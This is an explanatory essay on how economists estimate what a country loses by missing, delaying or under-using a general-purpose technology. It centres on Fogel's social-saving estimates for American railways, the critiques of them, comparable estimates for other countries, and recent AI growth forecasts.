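# Estimating what it costs a country to miss a general-purpose technology

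## What it means for a country to miss a general-purpose technology

Governments often receive estimates of what it would cost their countries to fall behind in a new technology, usually expressed as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU*, a study by Implement Consulting Group that Google commissioned, estimated that generative artificial intelligence (AI that produces text, images or code) would add 8% to the European Union's GDP in ten years if businesses adopted it widely, but only 2% if adoption came five years late. A minister who reads those figures will probably take the difference, 6% of GDP, as the cost of delay.

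The minister needs to know whether Europe would lose the six per cent every year from then on or only until its businesses caught up, what the consultants assumed Europeans would do without AI, and whether people would be worse off by as much as the loss in GDP. Economists have worked on questions like these since the 1960s, first for railways and later for steam power, electricity and computers. Their answers vary widely, partly because they have meant different things by "missing" a technology.

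### The term and the doubts about it

Steam, electricity and computers are among the few technologies that economists call general-purpose. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in 1995, defining these as technologies that people use across most of the economy, that keep improving, and that prompt further inventions in the sectors that use them. The electric motor, for example, led manufacturers to design lifts, washing machines and new machine tools around it. A country without electricity therefore also went without many inventions that depended on it, which is why governments worry more about these technologies than about a better way of making glass. The glossary of the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar definition, and the Bank counts AI as a general-purpose technology.

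A general-purpose technology does not necessarily speed up growth in every country that adopts it. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou tested the link using electricity, an undisputed example. They compared electricity use per manufacturing worker with growth in output per worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. In American manufacturing, growth in output per worker accelerated to about 5% a year in the 1920s. The other four countries electrified along similar paths, with quite different results. Britain and Japan sped up over the interwar years as a whole, France sped up in the 1920s and then stagnated, and Germany's growth rose from 2.1% a year before 1913 to 2.8% after 1925, too small a change to distinguish from the period's ordinary fluctuations.

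Ristuccia and Solomou also doubt that there are many general-purpose technologies. They cite the economic historian Alexander Field, who compared eleven published lists of them and found only steam, electricity and information technology on every list. Even steam is a doubtful case, because as late as 1870 two thirds of steam power was used in coal mining, cotton textiles and metal manufacture.

In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey (2016) replied to such critics that only the early theories predicted a slowdown followed by a surge. In later versions, a general-purpose technology can sustain growth without a visible jump. This answers the objection but gives a finance ministry less evidence to work with, because a technology could be general-purpose without having a detectable effect on growth statistics.

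The German figures also don't establish what electricity was worth to Germany. The country went through a series of economic shocks in the 1920s and 1930s, and its factories might have done much worse without electric power. Measuring its value requires an estimate of how Germany would have fared without electricity.

### Four ways to miss a technology

Economists measure a technology's effect against a counterfactual, which is what would have existed without the technology. A country can miss a technology in at least four ways, and each needs its own counterfactual.

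One way to miss a general-purpose technology is never to get it. The loss is the gap between an economy that has the technology and one that makes do with the next-best alternative, so it is small when the alternative is good, however impressive the technology. In the 1960s, the economic historian Robert Fogel imagined the United States of 1890 without railways, its freight moving by water and wagon, and estimated a loss of only a few per cent of national income. This comparison is useful for valuing a technology, but it is a poor description of what most governments face, because few countries go without one permanently.

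**Getting it late.** The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity about 40 and the internet about 20. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's first use in a leading country and its first use in another, and economists have linked long lags to lasting differences in income. The right counterfactual for a late country is the same country with the technology in place from the earlier date. The cost of the delay is the extra income the country would have earned in the years between, plus any shortfall that remained after it adopted the technology. A calculation like Fogel's would overstate this cost because it assumes the country never gets the technology.

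A country can miss a general-purpose technology by using it less than other countries do, even after it arrives. According to the World Bank, middle-income countries supplied half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The lag in first use of AI may therefore turn out to be almost nothing, while large differences remain in intensity of use, meaning how widely and heavily people use a technology once they have it. Ristuccia and Solomou found that for most of the interwar period, an American manufacturing worker used about three times as much electricity as a European one. One can also read this gap as a delay, since in the early 1920s the European countries and Japan were roughly where American industry had been in 1907.

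Part of this kind of shortfall may reflect higher prices, so the same country using as much as the leader can be a misleading counterfactual. In 1935 British manufacturers paid around 50% more for a unit of electricity than American ones did. Some of their low use was a sensible response to the price, and a British factory that used electricity as American factories did might well have lost money. An economist who attributes the whole difference to Britain's "missing" electricity is also assuming that Britain had cheap American fuel.

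A country can have plenty of a technology without producing it, and many countries fear depending on foreign suppliers in this way. The counterfactual is then the same country with its own industry, minus what that industry's workers and capital would have produced elsewhere. The usual example is Australia in the 1990s, which made few computers but bought many. *Information technology and Australia's productivity surge* (Parham, Roberts and Sun, 2001), a paper from the Australian government's Productivity Commission, found that information and communication technology contributed at least as much to growth in output per worker in Australia as in the United States. Making the equipment added at most 0.3 of a percentage point to American productivity growth. Use of the equipment "and other factors" gave Australia an improvement of 1.1 points.

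Most of Australia's acceleration came from those other factors. *Australia's productivity surge and its determinants*, a later paper from the Commission, measures total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. TFP rises when a firm gets more out of the same workers and machines, whereas output per worker also rises when the firm buys more machines. By that stricter measure, use of the technology accounted for only 0.2 or 0.3 of a point of the acceleration, and the remaining 0.8 or more came from long-delayed catching up that policy reforms had encouraged. Australia is still good evidence that a country can do without a computer industry, but much weaker evidence that buying computers caused its boom.

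The World Bank takes a similar view of AI. It distinguishes adopting existing tools, adapting them to local needs and advancing the technology by building leading models at home, and it advises developing countries to concentrate on the first two. It also warns that a handful of companies in a few economies control the leading models and the chips they run on. The Australian comparison does not help assess that risk, because Australia could buy computers throughout.

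### Levels and growth rates

Once the counterfactual is clear, the next step is to determine whether the country misses a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect is a one-time rise in income, even if it takes years to arrive. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate of income.

Suppose a country has an income of 100 and would grow by 2% a year without the technology. In one case, the technology raises its income by 5% over ten years and then has no further effect. In the other, it permanently raises the growth rate to 2.5%.

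| Year | Without the technology | Level effect of 5% | Growth effect of 0.5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 128 | 128 |
| 50 | 269 | 283 | 344 |

After ten years, a country that missed a level effect looks the same as one that missed a growth effect. After fifty years, the first is still about 5% poorer than it would have been, while the second is more than a fifth poorer and the loss is still growing.

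The consequences of a delay also depend on whether the effect is on the level or on growth. A country that gets the technology ten years late falls up to 5% behind if the effect is on the level, then closes the gap by year twenty. If the effect is on growth, it starts growing at 2.5% ten years late and stays about 5% behind permanently.

If the 8% in the European estimate is a level effect, and late adopters follow the same path five years behind, then the EU reaches its 8% in year fifteen, and the six points are a temporary gap in the year the consultants measured it. The cost would be several years of lower income, and a minister who included a six-point loss in every future budget would overstate it many times over.

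Most published forecasts of AI's economic effect are about the level of GDP rather than its growth rate. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) lists nine estimates, from about 1% to 45% or more. All but the highest are effects on the level of GDP, mostly over eight or ten years. The highest comes from a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which machines can do all human work and the economy grows by 45% a year.

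Other forecasters use growth rates. The Productivity Institute, in *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, estimated that closing what it calls Britain's AI "ambition gap" could raise productivity growth by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year. That would add up to 5% to 7% over ten years, close to the gap in the European study, but 16% to 23% over thirty, so the yearly figure means little without knowing how long the gain is supposed to last.

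### GDP and welfare

A country's GDP can also stay the same while its people become better off. Suppose households in a small country buy a million imported computers a year at €1,000 each. The price falls to €500, and they buy 1.5 million. The country makes no computers, so it produces what it did before and its GDP at constant prices does not change. Yet households save €500 on each of the million computers they would have bought anyway, or €500 million in total. The buyers of the extra half million valued a computer at between €500 and €1,000, so they gain €250 each on average if their valuations are spread evenly across that range, which adds €125 million. The total gain of €625 million is the rise in consumer surplus, the difference between the most buyers would have paid and what they did pay.

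The country that makes the computers has the opposite problem. Suppose it makes 1.5 million computers instead of 1 million with the same workers and factories. Its output at the old prices rises by €500 million, but its export earnings fall from €1 billion to €750 million, so it can afford fewer foreign goods than before.

Mann (2011), in *Information Technology, Globalization, and Growth*, applied this reasoning to 36 countries from 2000 to 2007. She calculated how much each gained from falling hardware prices, including the indirect gains from lower costs elsewhere in the economy, and found that importers did better on average than exporters. Among importers, each additional one per cent of GDP by which spending exceeded production went with a gain about one and a half per cent of GDP larger. Part of this result follows from the method, since she computed the gains from prices and spending.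 Individual countries also differed widely from the average. Most exporters still gained overall, thanks to economies of scale. But a government that looked only at GDP, or only at its share of world production, would have misjudged which countries were benefiting most from computers.

GDP can mislead in the other direction too. The Council of Economic Advisers calculated that AI-related investment raised American GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and suggested that this seemed to rule out the lowest forecasts. That inference is shaky because spending on data centres counts towards GDP as companies build them, whether or not they later raise productivity, and the forecasts are for GDP a decade from now.

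Neither GDP nor consumer surplus easily captures spillovers, which are gains or losses to people other than those who buy or sell the technology. For example, a firm gains if it hires workers whom a competitor paid to train on a new machine, and households lose if soot from a nearby steam engine dirties their washing. Some spillovers eventually show up in GDP, but others never do. They matter most in arguments for a home-grown industry, because its advocates usually expect engineers, suppliers and ideas to spread from it to the rest of the economy. An estimate that leaves spillovers out may therefore undervalue producing the technology.

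Economists estimate the cost of missing a general-purpose technology in several ways. Social-saving calculations estimate how much more the same work would cost with the next-best alternative, and trade models estimate the value of the connections that a railway creates between places. Growth accounting splits measured growth into the contributions of labour, capital and TFP to estimate how much of a country's growth came from a technology. Studies of electrification compare places that got power at different times, and records of late adoption help economists estimate how delay affected national income. AI has little history to study, so economists forecast its gains from the tasks it affects and the cost it saves on each, ask experts what growth they expect, and check early data on who is using it and how much.

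## Social savings: Fogel's estimate for American railways

Around 1960, most historians took it for granted that the United States could not have grown as it did without railways. Christopher Savage, a historian of transport, thought one could hardly exaggerate their influence. The economist W. W. Rostow put the United States first among the countries where railways had been "decisive" in starting sustained growth. The evidence looked strong. Chicago had overtaken St Louis thanks to better rail connections, and many canals had closed. In 1851–52 boats carried six times as much freight as railways, but by 1889 railways carried five times as much as boats.

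Fogel (1962), in *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of Railroads in American Economic Growth*, accepted these facts but denied that they proved the point. A shift of traffic from boats to trains shows that trains were cheaper, but not by how much. He imagined a Chicago merchant who sells wheat at 90 cents a bushel and makes a profit of 9 cents. If a railway saves him 2 cents a bushel, his profit rises by 22%, so he and his competitors will abandon the boats. Yet the country would save only $3.3 million a year, in an economy of about $12 billion. In Chicago Booth Review's *What If Railroads Didn’t Change the World?* (2013), a colleague who taught the paper alongside Fogel makes the same point about video recorders. VHS drove Betamax out of the market in the 1980s, but we can infer little from that about how much better off its buyers were.

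### The formula

Fogel asked how much more it would have cost in 1890 to ship exactly the same goods between the same places without railways. He called the difference the social saving. Leunig (2010), in *Social savings*, a review of the method, gives the general formula:

social saving = (old unit cost − new unit cost) × quantity bought at the new cost

Suppose a country's railways carry 10 million tons of grain a year at $3 a ton, and boats would have carried it at $5. The social saving is $2 × 10 million, or $20 million, which is 2% of national income if that income is $1 billion. Without railways, the country would have to take $20 million worth of workers and equipment away from other uses to move the same grain, and would have $20 million less of other goods and services.

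Historians can rarely find out what a defunct canal company spent to move one more ton, so they use the price it charged. The price is a good substitute if competition kept it close to that cost.

### The 1890 calculation

Fogel began with farm trade between regions. By 1890 the states from New England to Pennsylvania grew only 36% of the wheat they consumed. About ten Midwestern cities shipped grain and meat to them and to the South. Fogel counted shipments of wheat, maize, beef and pork, which totaled 15.7 million tons a year. From a random sample of thirty routes, he calculated an average journey of 926 miles by rail and 1,574 by water.

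Shipping wheat from Chicago to New York cost 0.52 cents per ton-mile (one ton carried one mile) by rail and 0.14 cents by water. Freight charges for the shipments of 1890 were about $87 million, and would have been about $49 million if everything had gone by water. On these charges alone, railways seemed to have cost the country $38 million. Shippers used them anyway because water transport had other costs, which Fogel estimated one by one.

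| Item | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Freight charges: all-water cost minus actual cost | −38 |
| Cargo losses | 6 |
| Moving cargo from one vessel to another | 16 |
| Larger stocks to cover slow boats and frozen canals | 48 |
| Wagons to cities away from water | 20 |
| Capital costs of waterways that taxpayers funded | 18 |
| Social saving | 70 |

The largest item is the cost of coping with slow boats and with ice that closed the northern waterways for five months a year. Fogel reasoned that merchants could have managed by holding more stock. He allowed one extra month's stock for the slow boats and five for the winter, a total of half a year's shipments, worth $297 million. At 6% interest, the money tied up in that stock would have cost $18 million a year, and storage another $30 million.

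The total of $70 million was 0.6% of gross national product (GNP, a measure of national income close to GDP), which Fogel reported as "about 1 per cent". Even if the railways had carried the goods free, the saving would have been only 1.3%. He calculated that a 1% loss in the level of GNP would have delayed American growth by about three months. Davis, an economic historian who reviewed Fogel's 1964 book, applies the three months to railways as a whole. That is too short, because at the same pace Fogel's eventual figure of 4.7% for all freight would mean a delay of about fourteen months.

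The 1964 book added trade within regions, mainly the trip from the farm to the nearest big market. The alternative was often a wagon, which cost about 25 cents per ton-mile, compared with less than a cent by rail. The stricter of Fogel's two estimates, which he called alpha, follows the formula in assuming that the same crops travel from the same farms to the same towns. Using a sample of counties in the North Atlantic region, he put alpha at 2.5% of GNP, or 2.8% with indirect costs such as extra stocks.

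Alpha includes transport costs that nobody would have paid. A ton of maize sold for about $13 in Chicago, and moving it a hundred miles by wagon would have cost $25. A farmer that far from water would have grown something else or never settled there, and the railway's value to a farm can't exceed the value of its crops. Fogel therefore made an adjusted estimate, beta, which assumes that the remotest land goes out of use and counts the value of that land as the loss. Three quarters of the land was in Illinois, Iowa, Nebraska and Kansas. Beta came to 1.8% of GNP, or 2.1% with indirect costs. Fogel then allowed for the extra canals and better roads that he thought Americans would have built, which cut alpha to 1.2% and beta to 1.0%.

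The most valuable lines were those that replaced wagons. Leunig reports that replacing wagons accounts for 85% of the full alpha estimate. Albert Fishlow, who studied the railways of 1859 at about the same time as Fogel, found that the trunk lines provided only 8% of the total saving, although they were the busiest in the country. Most of them ran along routes that already had good canals.

Farm goods together gave a saving of about 1.8% of GNP. Fogel then extended the result to all other freight and concluded that the total was at most 4.7%. More than half of his best-known number therefore rests on an extrapolation, which Leunig describes as rather crude. *Productivity and Technological Change in the Railroad Sector, 1840–1910* (Fishlow, 1966) reports that railways carried 80 billion ton-miles in 1890 at an average of 0.92 cents per ton-mile. A saving of 4.7% of GNP, about $560 million,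 is 0.7 cents per ton-mile, so Fogel's figure implies that other transport would have cost about 1.6 cents on average, or 1.8 times the rail rate.

Fishlow disagreed. He had estimated a freight saving of 3.7% of GNP for 1859, when the railways carried about a thirtieth of the 1890 traffic, and he put the 1890 saving at around double Fogel's figure. Crafts (2004), in *Social Savings as a Measure of the Contribution of a New Technology*, notes that Fishlow was still defending at least 10% in 2000. The two men used the same formula, and Leunig attributes such gaps largely to the handling of data, above all to the cost of the alternative. A saving of 5% of GNP means that other transport would have cost about 1.6 cents per ton-mile on average, while a saving of 10% means about 2.4 cents. Both estimates therefore depend on the price of a service that hardly anyone was still selling for most of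 those journeys.

### When demand responds to price

Fogel multiplied the cost difference by the quantity that railways actually carried. This is correct only if people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. Fogel therefore assumed that the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%, was zero.

For the small country whose imported computers fell in price by €500, the social saving is €500 × 1.5 million, or €750 million, which is more than the €625 million gain in consumer surplus.

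The gap grows with the fall in price. Suppose the elasticity is minus one, so that people spend the same total amount whatever the price. Choose units so that the new price is 1 and the quantity bought at that price is also 1. The old price is then some number *r*, and the quantity bought at any price *p* is 1/*p*. The social saving is (*r* − 1) × 1. To find the gain in consumer surplus, let the price fall from *r* to 1 in tiny steps. At each step, buyers save the size of the step on each of the 1/*p* units they buy at that price, and the savings add up to the natural logarithm of *r*. So:

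consumer surplus ÷ social saving = ln *r* ÷ (*r* − 1)

For a fivefold fall in price this is 1.61 ÷ 4, or 40%. It is 69% when the price halves and 26% when the price falls tenfold. When the price falls by only a tenth, it is 95%, so the two measures nearly agree.

According to Leunig's review, changing the elasticity from zero to minus one cuts Fogel's saving on farm goods by 28%, Fishlow's freight saving by 48%, and J. Hayden Boyd and Gary Walton's estimate of the saving on passenger travel by 45%. Under the formula, the cut is larger when the alternative costs more relative to rail. A cut of 28% corresponds to an alternative that costs about 1.9 times as much as rail, a cut of 45% to three times as much, and a cut of 48% to 3.3 times. Fogel's estimate falls least because he thought boats were nearly as good as rail.

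Crafts suggests that the true elasticity of demand for freight was probably closer to −0.5, and that, as a rule of thumb, published savings are then about double the true figure. That rule fits countries where the alternative cost about nine times as much as rail. Fogel's total implies a ratio of 1.8, at which the savings are overstated by only about 15%.

The correction matters more for general-purpose technologies than for small improvements, because the price of a general-purpose technology often falls a long way and few people bought the old version. Leunig applies the formula to Ford's production line, which cut the price of a Model T by $786 in 1916 dollars between 1909 and 1916. Ford sold 577,036 of them in 1916, which gives a social saving of $453 million, about 1% of American GDP. Leunig calls this figure unambiguous, but few of those buyers would have paid the 1909 price. With a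 price elasticity of demand of minus one, their gain is a little over half as much.

### Productivity and growth accounting

Social saving is closely related to total factor productivity (TFP). If wages and interest rates stay the same, a carrier that halves the cost of moving a ton gets twice the output from the same labour and capital. Crafts uses this to show that the social saving, as a share of GDP, equals the percentage by which the new technology is more productive than the old one, times the industry's revenue as a share of GDP. In 1890 shippers paid railways about $740 million for freight, or 6% of GNP. Fogel's total implies that other transport would have cost 77% more, and 77% of 6% is roughly his 4.7%.

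Growth accounting produces a larger number than social saving because it also counts the return on the capital invested in the technology. Suppose investors put $1 billion into railways and earn an ordinary return of 6%. Growth accounting includes that $60 million in the railways' contribution to income, but without railways the investors would have put their money into mills or canals and earned roughly the same amount. According to Crafts, growth accounting measures how much a technology contributed to growth, while social saving measures how much slower growth would have been without it. A government that uses growth accounting figures to estimate the cost of missing a technology will therefore overestimate it.

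Leunig ranks the measures accordingly. Except in the rare cases where demand doesn't fall as the price rises, consumer surplus is smaller than social saving, social saving equals the TFP contribution, and growth accounting gives the largest figure of all. Estimates for information technology that Crafts collects follow this pattern only in part. For the United States in 1995–2000, growth accounting attributes 1.29 percentage points of growth a year to the technology, 0.86 from capital and 0.43 from TFP. A calculation on social-saving lines by Tamim Bayoumi and Markus Haacker gives 0.59 for 1992–99. (Leunig points out that the two economists really measured consumer surplus.)

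For Ireland, growth accounting gives a contribution of 3.82 points, while social saving gives 0.39. The TFP contribution alone, at 3.02 points, is nearly eight times the social saving. Ireland made a lot of computer equipment and exported most of it, so foreign buyers got much of the benefit as prices fell, as in Mann's study. Leunig's ranking holds for a country that uses roughly what it produces.

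### The upper-bound argument

Fogel wanted an upper bound on the social saving, so where he had to guess, he usually chose the assumption that made railways look more valuable. For example, he allowed an extra month for shipping by boat, although freight trains averaged about 12 miles an hour and Great Lakes boats more than 9, which suggests a difference of less than a week. He also kept the pattern of shipments fixed, even though Americans without railways would have moved some farming closer to the eastern cities. He argued that if the saving was small even under these assumptions, the true loss must have been smaller still, and railways could not have been indispensable.

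McClelland (1968), in *Railroads, American Growth, and the New Economic History*, criticised Fogel's use of prices in place of costs. If a canal charges 20 cents per ton-mile but moving one more ton costs it only 5, then shifting the railway's wheat to the canal would use 5 cents' worth of extra resources per ton-mile. The other 15 cents would go towards the canal's fixed costs and its owner's profits. Fogel's method would count all 20 cents, which exaggerates the value of railways, so his estimate would still be an upper bound. It might not be one if railways charged more than their own costs, because the true saving would then be larger than the price difference, or if canals would have become congested and expensive once they had to carry everything.

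In *Notes on the Social Saving Controversy*, Fogel (1979) answered critics by recalculating the farm saving. It rose from 1.78% of GNP to 1.93% when he set rail rates at cost and let traffic grow in response, to 1.81% when he instead corrected disputed freight rates, and to about 1.9% when he doubled the construction cost of his hypothetical canals. On monopoly, he noted that state and private canals earned only 1.3% on their construction cost in 1889, and that the 4,749 boats on New York's canals in 1883 had almost as many owners. He also cited Fishlow's observation that, in McClelland's own data, canal traffic doubled between 1859 and 1863 with hardly any change in rates.

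These replies are convincing for farm goods but less so for the 2.9 points of GNP that Fogel added for other freight. None of his adjustments is nearly large enough to explain the gap between his estimate and Fishlow's.

The ceiling also covers only the gains of people who ship things. Cheaper transport may also let factories grow larger and produce at lower cost. The economic historian Paul David thought this benefit could be ten times the social saving, though he gave no examples. Fogel examined the best case he could find, Bessemer steel, which large works made more cheaply than small ones and which railways bought for their track. The extra gain was at most $7 million, or 0.06% of GNP. Crafts cites modern work that suggests a figure between David's and Fogel's. Market power in the industries that use transport adds about 10% to the benefits in Britain in the late 1990s, and the addition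 is as much as 50% in simulations where firms also gain from locating near each other. Adding 50% would raise Fogel's 4.7% to about 7%.

Social saving also cannot show how the structure of an economy would have changed, because the method holds the pattern of trade fixed. A small loss in national income could therefore accompany a severe loss in one region. Fogel wrote in 1962 that even if the saving were only a quarter of one per cent of income, losing it might be enough to end most of the Midwest's surplus farming. In 1979 he discussed Jeffrey Williamson's model of the whole American economy, in which a rise in transport costs as large as Fishlow's estimate could have stopped all farm shipments from the Midwest to the East and made the United States a net importer of food.

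The 4.7% also excludes passengers, whose main gain was time. If a railway gets a salesman to his customers faster during working hours, the extra sales appear in GDP, but getting a family to the seaside faster may leave GDP unchanged, even though the family would have paid for the speed. A social-saving estimate can include both kinds of time, so it can exceed the rise in measured income. Boyd and Walton estimated a passenger saving of 2.6% of GNP for the United States in 1890, counting travel time and using an elasticity of minus one, which is more than Fogel's total saving on farm goods. If his 28% correction held for all freight, freight and passengers together would come to about 6% of GNP, so 4.7% is not a ceiling on the value of American railways, even before any scale economies.

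Time also makes passenger savings hard to calculate. Crafts notes that rail passengers often paid higher fares than other forms of transport charged. On fares alone, the formula would give a negative saving for a service that people clearly preferred, so researchers have to put a price on the hours saved. Before the railways, travellers could not buy such speed at any price.

British estimates show how much the result then depends on demand. The economic historian James Foreman-Peck calculated that by 1865 railways had cut the cost of travel in England and Wales to an eighth of the stagecoach price or less, and that the elasticity of demand was minus 1.3. Leunig shows that, with those figures, the social saving is 4.5 times the gain in consumer surplus. With Foreman-Peck's alternative figures, a twelvefold fall in price and an elasticity of minus 1.5, it is 7.7 times. On the first set of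 figures, people would have made only about one in fifteen of their 1865 journeys at coach prices. The strict formula still values the other fourteen at the coach fare, which those passengers would not have paid.

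## Choosing the alternative: railway estimates across countries

Fogel's estimate of 4.7% of national income assumes that, without railways, Americans could have moved goods on the lakes, rivers and canals they already used. He also calculated what railways would have been worth if wagons had been the only alternative, which Leunig reports as more than a third of national income in 1890. For farm trade between regions, where boats were available, Fogel's figure was about 1%.

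The strict formula gives an impossible answer when applied to all freight, because moving the railway traffic of 1890 by wagon would have cost about $20 billion, far more than the whole national income. Americans with only wagons would have shipped much less. Even allowing for that, the choice of alternative matters. With a demand elasticity of minus one, the consumer surplus gained from railways is about 20% of national income if the alternative was wagons, and about 3.5% if it was Fogel's mixture of boats and wagons.

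At the opposite extreme, the economic historian Stanley Lebergott argued that if boats and trains both survived in competition, neither could have been cheaper, so the saving must have been zero. That follows only if shippers thought the two were interchangeable. Leunig's counterexample is the mail-order company Sears, whose 1897 catalogue ran to 786 pages and offered perhaps 40,000 products. Sears needed to deliver huge numbers of orders quickly and reliably, and canal boats were poorly suited to that.

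### Fogel's canals

Most of the miles in Fogel's imagined economy without railways are on water, but 85% of his strict saving comes from replacing wagons. Suppose a farmer sends a ton of wheat 20 miles by wagon to a canal and then 500 miles by boat. The wagon costs $5 at 25 cents per ton-mile, and the boat costs 70 cents at the rate from Chicago to New York, so the wagon trip is 4% of the distance but almost nine tenths of the cost.

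A new canal that halved the wagon trip would save this farmer $2.50 a ton, so it matters a lot whether Americans without railways would have dug more canals. Fogel argued that 37 more, totaling 5,000 miles, would have been worth building. He used detailed topographical maps to set out their routes and gradients, much as a canal engineer would.

Leunig admires the hypothetical canals because readers can judge them for themselves. Their freight rates are harder to check. McClelland's point about congestion applies to these canals, but heavier traffic might also have paid for bigger and cheaper boats. People had long stopped trying to improve canals by 1890, so there is little evidence either way.

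The economic historian John Coatsworth, in *Indispensable Railroads in a Backward Economy* (1979), thought Fogel and Fishlow were really disagreeing about which waterways to compare railways with. He pointed out that even in a country with cheap water transport, the saving from railways can become very large if people build railways instead of canals and leave rivers undredged. An economist who compares railways with the waterways of 1890 will therefore find a larger saving than one who compares them with the waterways Americans would have had by then without railways.

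### How much the imagined economy may change

Gary Hawke, who studied the railways of England and Wales, and Jacob Metzer, who studied Russia's, kept the shipments of a given year fixed, as Fishlow did. This measures how much the railways saved on that year's transport, but it is a poor guide to how the country would have developed without them. Fogel's adjusted version, in which farmers abandon remote land and investors dig canals, partly addresses this. Leunig warns that such adjustments are bound to be ad hoc and turn the social saving into something closer to consumer surplus.

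Economists must also decide how much the older transport would have improved without railways. Bogart, Chaudhary and Herranz-Loncán (2023), in *The Growth Contribution of Colonial Indian Railways in Comparative Perspective*, compared India's railways in 1912 with its bullocks and boats of around 1850, after adjusting the old freight rates for inflation. They left out any later progress on roads and water because they wanted to know how much railways had added to growth since 1850. To estimate what India would have lost without railways, they would have had to guess how much its roads and boats would have improved in those sixty years. When they used freight rates from the 1870s instead, the gain in consumer surplus from rail freight fell from 8.4% of GDP to 7.4%.

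In *Transport Technology and Economic Expansion*, the economic historian Herranz-Loncán also assumed no progress in the older transport in Latin America. He argued that the error is small because roads improved little before 1914 and many of the recorded road prices date from the nineteenth century. This is a good defence of the figures as a measure of growth, but a weaker one if the question is what these countries would have done without railways, since governments with no railways to build might have spent more on roads.

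Fogel's critics have also argued that the older transport would have been worse without competition from railways. Fogel assumed that if nobody had built a railway, water carriers would have charged the same rates as in 1890, when they were competing with trains. According to *Railroad Redux* (2001), a magazine article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the economists Thomas Holmes and James Schmitz disagreed because dockers' unions controlled the points where cargo had to change vessels, many coastal routes had only enough trade for one large shipping company, and American law kept foreign ships out of domestic trade. Dockers in New Orleans, New York and the Great Lakes ports earned two to three times as much per hour as other freight handlers. After railways gave cotton shippers a way to avoid New Orleans, some unions there changed their rules between 1885 and 1905 so that work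 went 20% faster.

Holmes and Schmitz expected a full calculation to give a figure much larger than 5% of national income, but did not offer one. Fogel's evidence that canal boats had thousands of owners does not answer their objection, since a union that controls a dock can charge a monopoly price however many boats compete. But high dock wages mostly moved money from shippers to dockers, and only the slow work wasted resources. If the $16 million that Fogel allowed for moving farm cargo between vessels had been three times as high without competition from railways, his estimate of the saving from railways would have risen by about 0.3% of GNP. Other freight would add to this, so the objection could raise the 4.7% noticeably, but expensive docks alone would probably not make it several times larger.

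Social saving also leaves out the return on railway capital, which assumes that investors would have earned about as much elsewhere in the country. Herranz-Loncán doubts this for Latin America, because most railway capital there was foreign and some of it might not have come otherwise. Bogart and colleagues assume that without railways India would have received none of the British money invested in them, much of which came with a government guarantee of 5% dividends. On that assumption, railway investment added 0.07 percentage points a year to growth in Indian income per person, on top of 0.17 points from cheaper transport and railway profits.

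However, foreign owners take much of the return on foreign capital. Six companies earned more than 85% of Mexico's railway revenue in 1910, and they paid out a third of it in interest and dividends. Coatsworth assumed that 95% of these payments, apart from the government's share, left the country. Counting the return on foreign capital therefore improves the estimate of the loss in GDP but worsens the estimate of the loss to Mexicans.

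### Estimates for other countries

Economists have made similar calculations for many other countries. Summerhill (2005), in *Big Social Savings in a Small Laggard Economy*, found that Brazil's railways brought large gains from freight and small ones from passengers. The table gives savings on freight only, most of them calculated with the strict formula.

| Country | Year | Saving, % of national income | Assumed alternative | Reported by |
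|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 1865 | 4.1 | Mainly canals and coastal ships | Leunig |
| Spain | 1878 | 4.4 or 7.5 | Mainly overland transport | Herranz-Loncán; Leunig |
| Spain | 1912 | 12.7 or 11 | Mainly overland transport | Herranz-Loncán; Leunig |
| Mexico | 1910 | 24.9 or 38.5 | Roads only | Herranz-Loncán |
| Brazil | 1913 | 18 or 38 | Roads only, with two different price indices | Herranz-Loncán |
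| Argentina | 1913 | 20.6 | 87% overland, 13% by river | Herranz-Loncán |
| Uruguay | 1912–13 | 3.8 | 79% overland, 21% by river | Herranz-Loncán |
| India | 1912 | 22.9 | 55% by road, 45% by water, at rates from about 1850 | Bogart and colleagues |
| Russia | 1907 | 4.5 | Same freight by older transport | Herranz-Loncán |
| Colombia | 1924 | 4.8 | Same freight by older transport | Leunig |
| Colombia | 1927 | 3.4 or 7.9 | Same freight by older transport | Herranz-Loncán |
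| China | 1933 | 0.5 | Same freight by older transport | Leunig |

Coatsworth explained such differences by how much railways saved on each ton, which depended mainly on whether a country had cheap water transport, and by how many tons they carried. Crafts's version of the formula separates the two by multiplying an industry's revenue share by its cost advantage. Mexico's railways earned 2.6% of GDP from freight, and the old transport cost 10.5 times as much, so the saving is 2.6% × 9.5, or about 25% of GDP. Bogart and colleagues give both quantities for six economies, including the Cape Colony in what is now South Africa.

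| Economy | Freight revenue, % of GDP | Old freight rate ÷ rail rate | Saving, % of GDP | Gain in consumer surplus, % of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1910 | 2.6 | 10.5 | 24.3 | 11.5 |
| India, 1912 | 1.8 | 13.3 | 22.9 | 8.4 |
| Argentina, 1913 | 3.6 | 6.7 | 20.6 | 11.6 |
| Brazil, 1913 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 18.8 | 9.0 |
| Cape Colony, 1905 | 5.6 | 3.2 | 12.0 | 8.1 |
| Uruguay, 1912–13 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 2.2 |

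American railways earned more from freight in 1890, relative to national income, than the railways of any of these economies. Their saving was a far smaller share of national income than Mexico's or Brazil's because Fogel's alternative cost only 1.8 times as much as rail. In Mexico and Brazil hardly any railway ran alongside a navigable river or coast, so Coatsworth and Summerhill assumed that all the freight would have gone by road.

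Latin America's figures are also high because its railways came late. Herranz-Loncán notes that Britain's first railways charged about as much as the canals and coastal ships they competed with, and became cheaper over the following decades. Latin American countries bought a technology that British and American engineers had already improved, and used it to replace mule trains and carts. A large saving therefore reflects both poor earlier transport and good railways.

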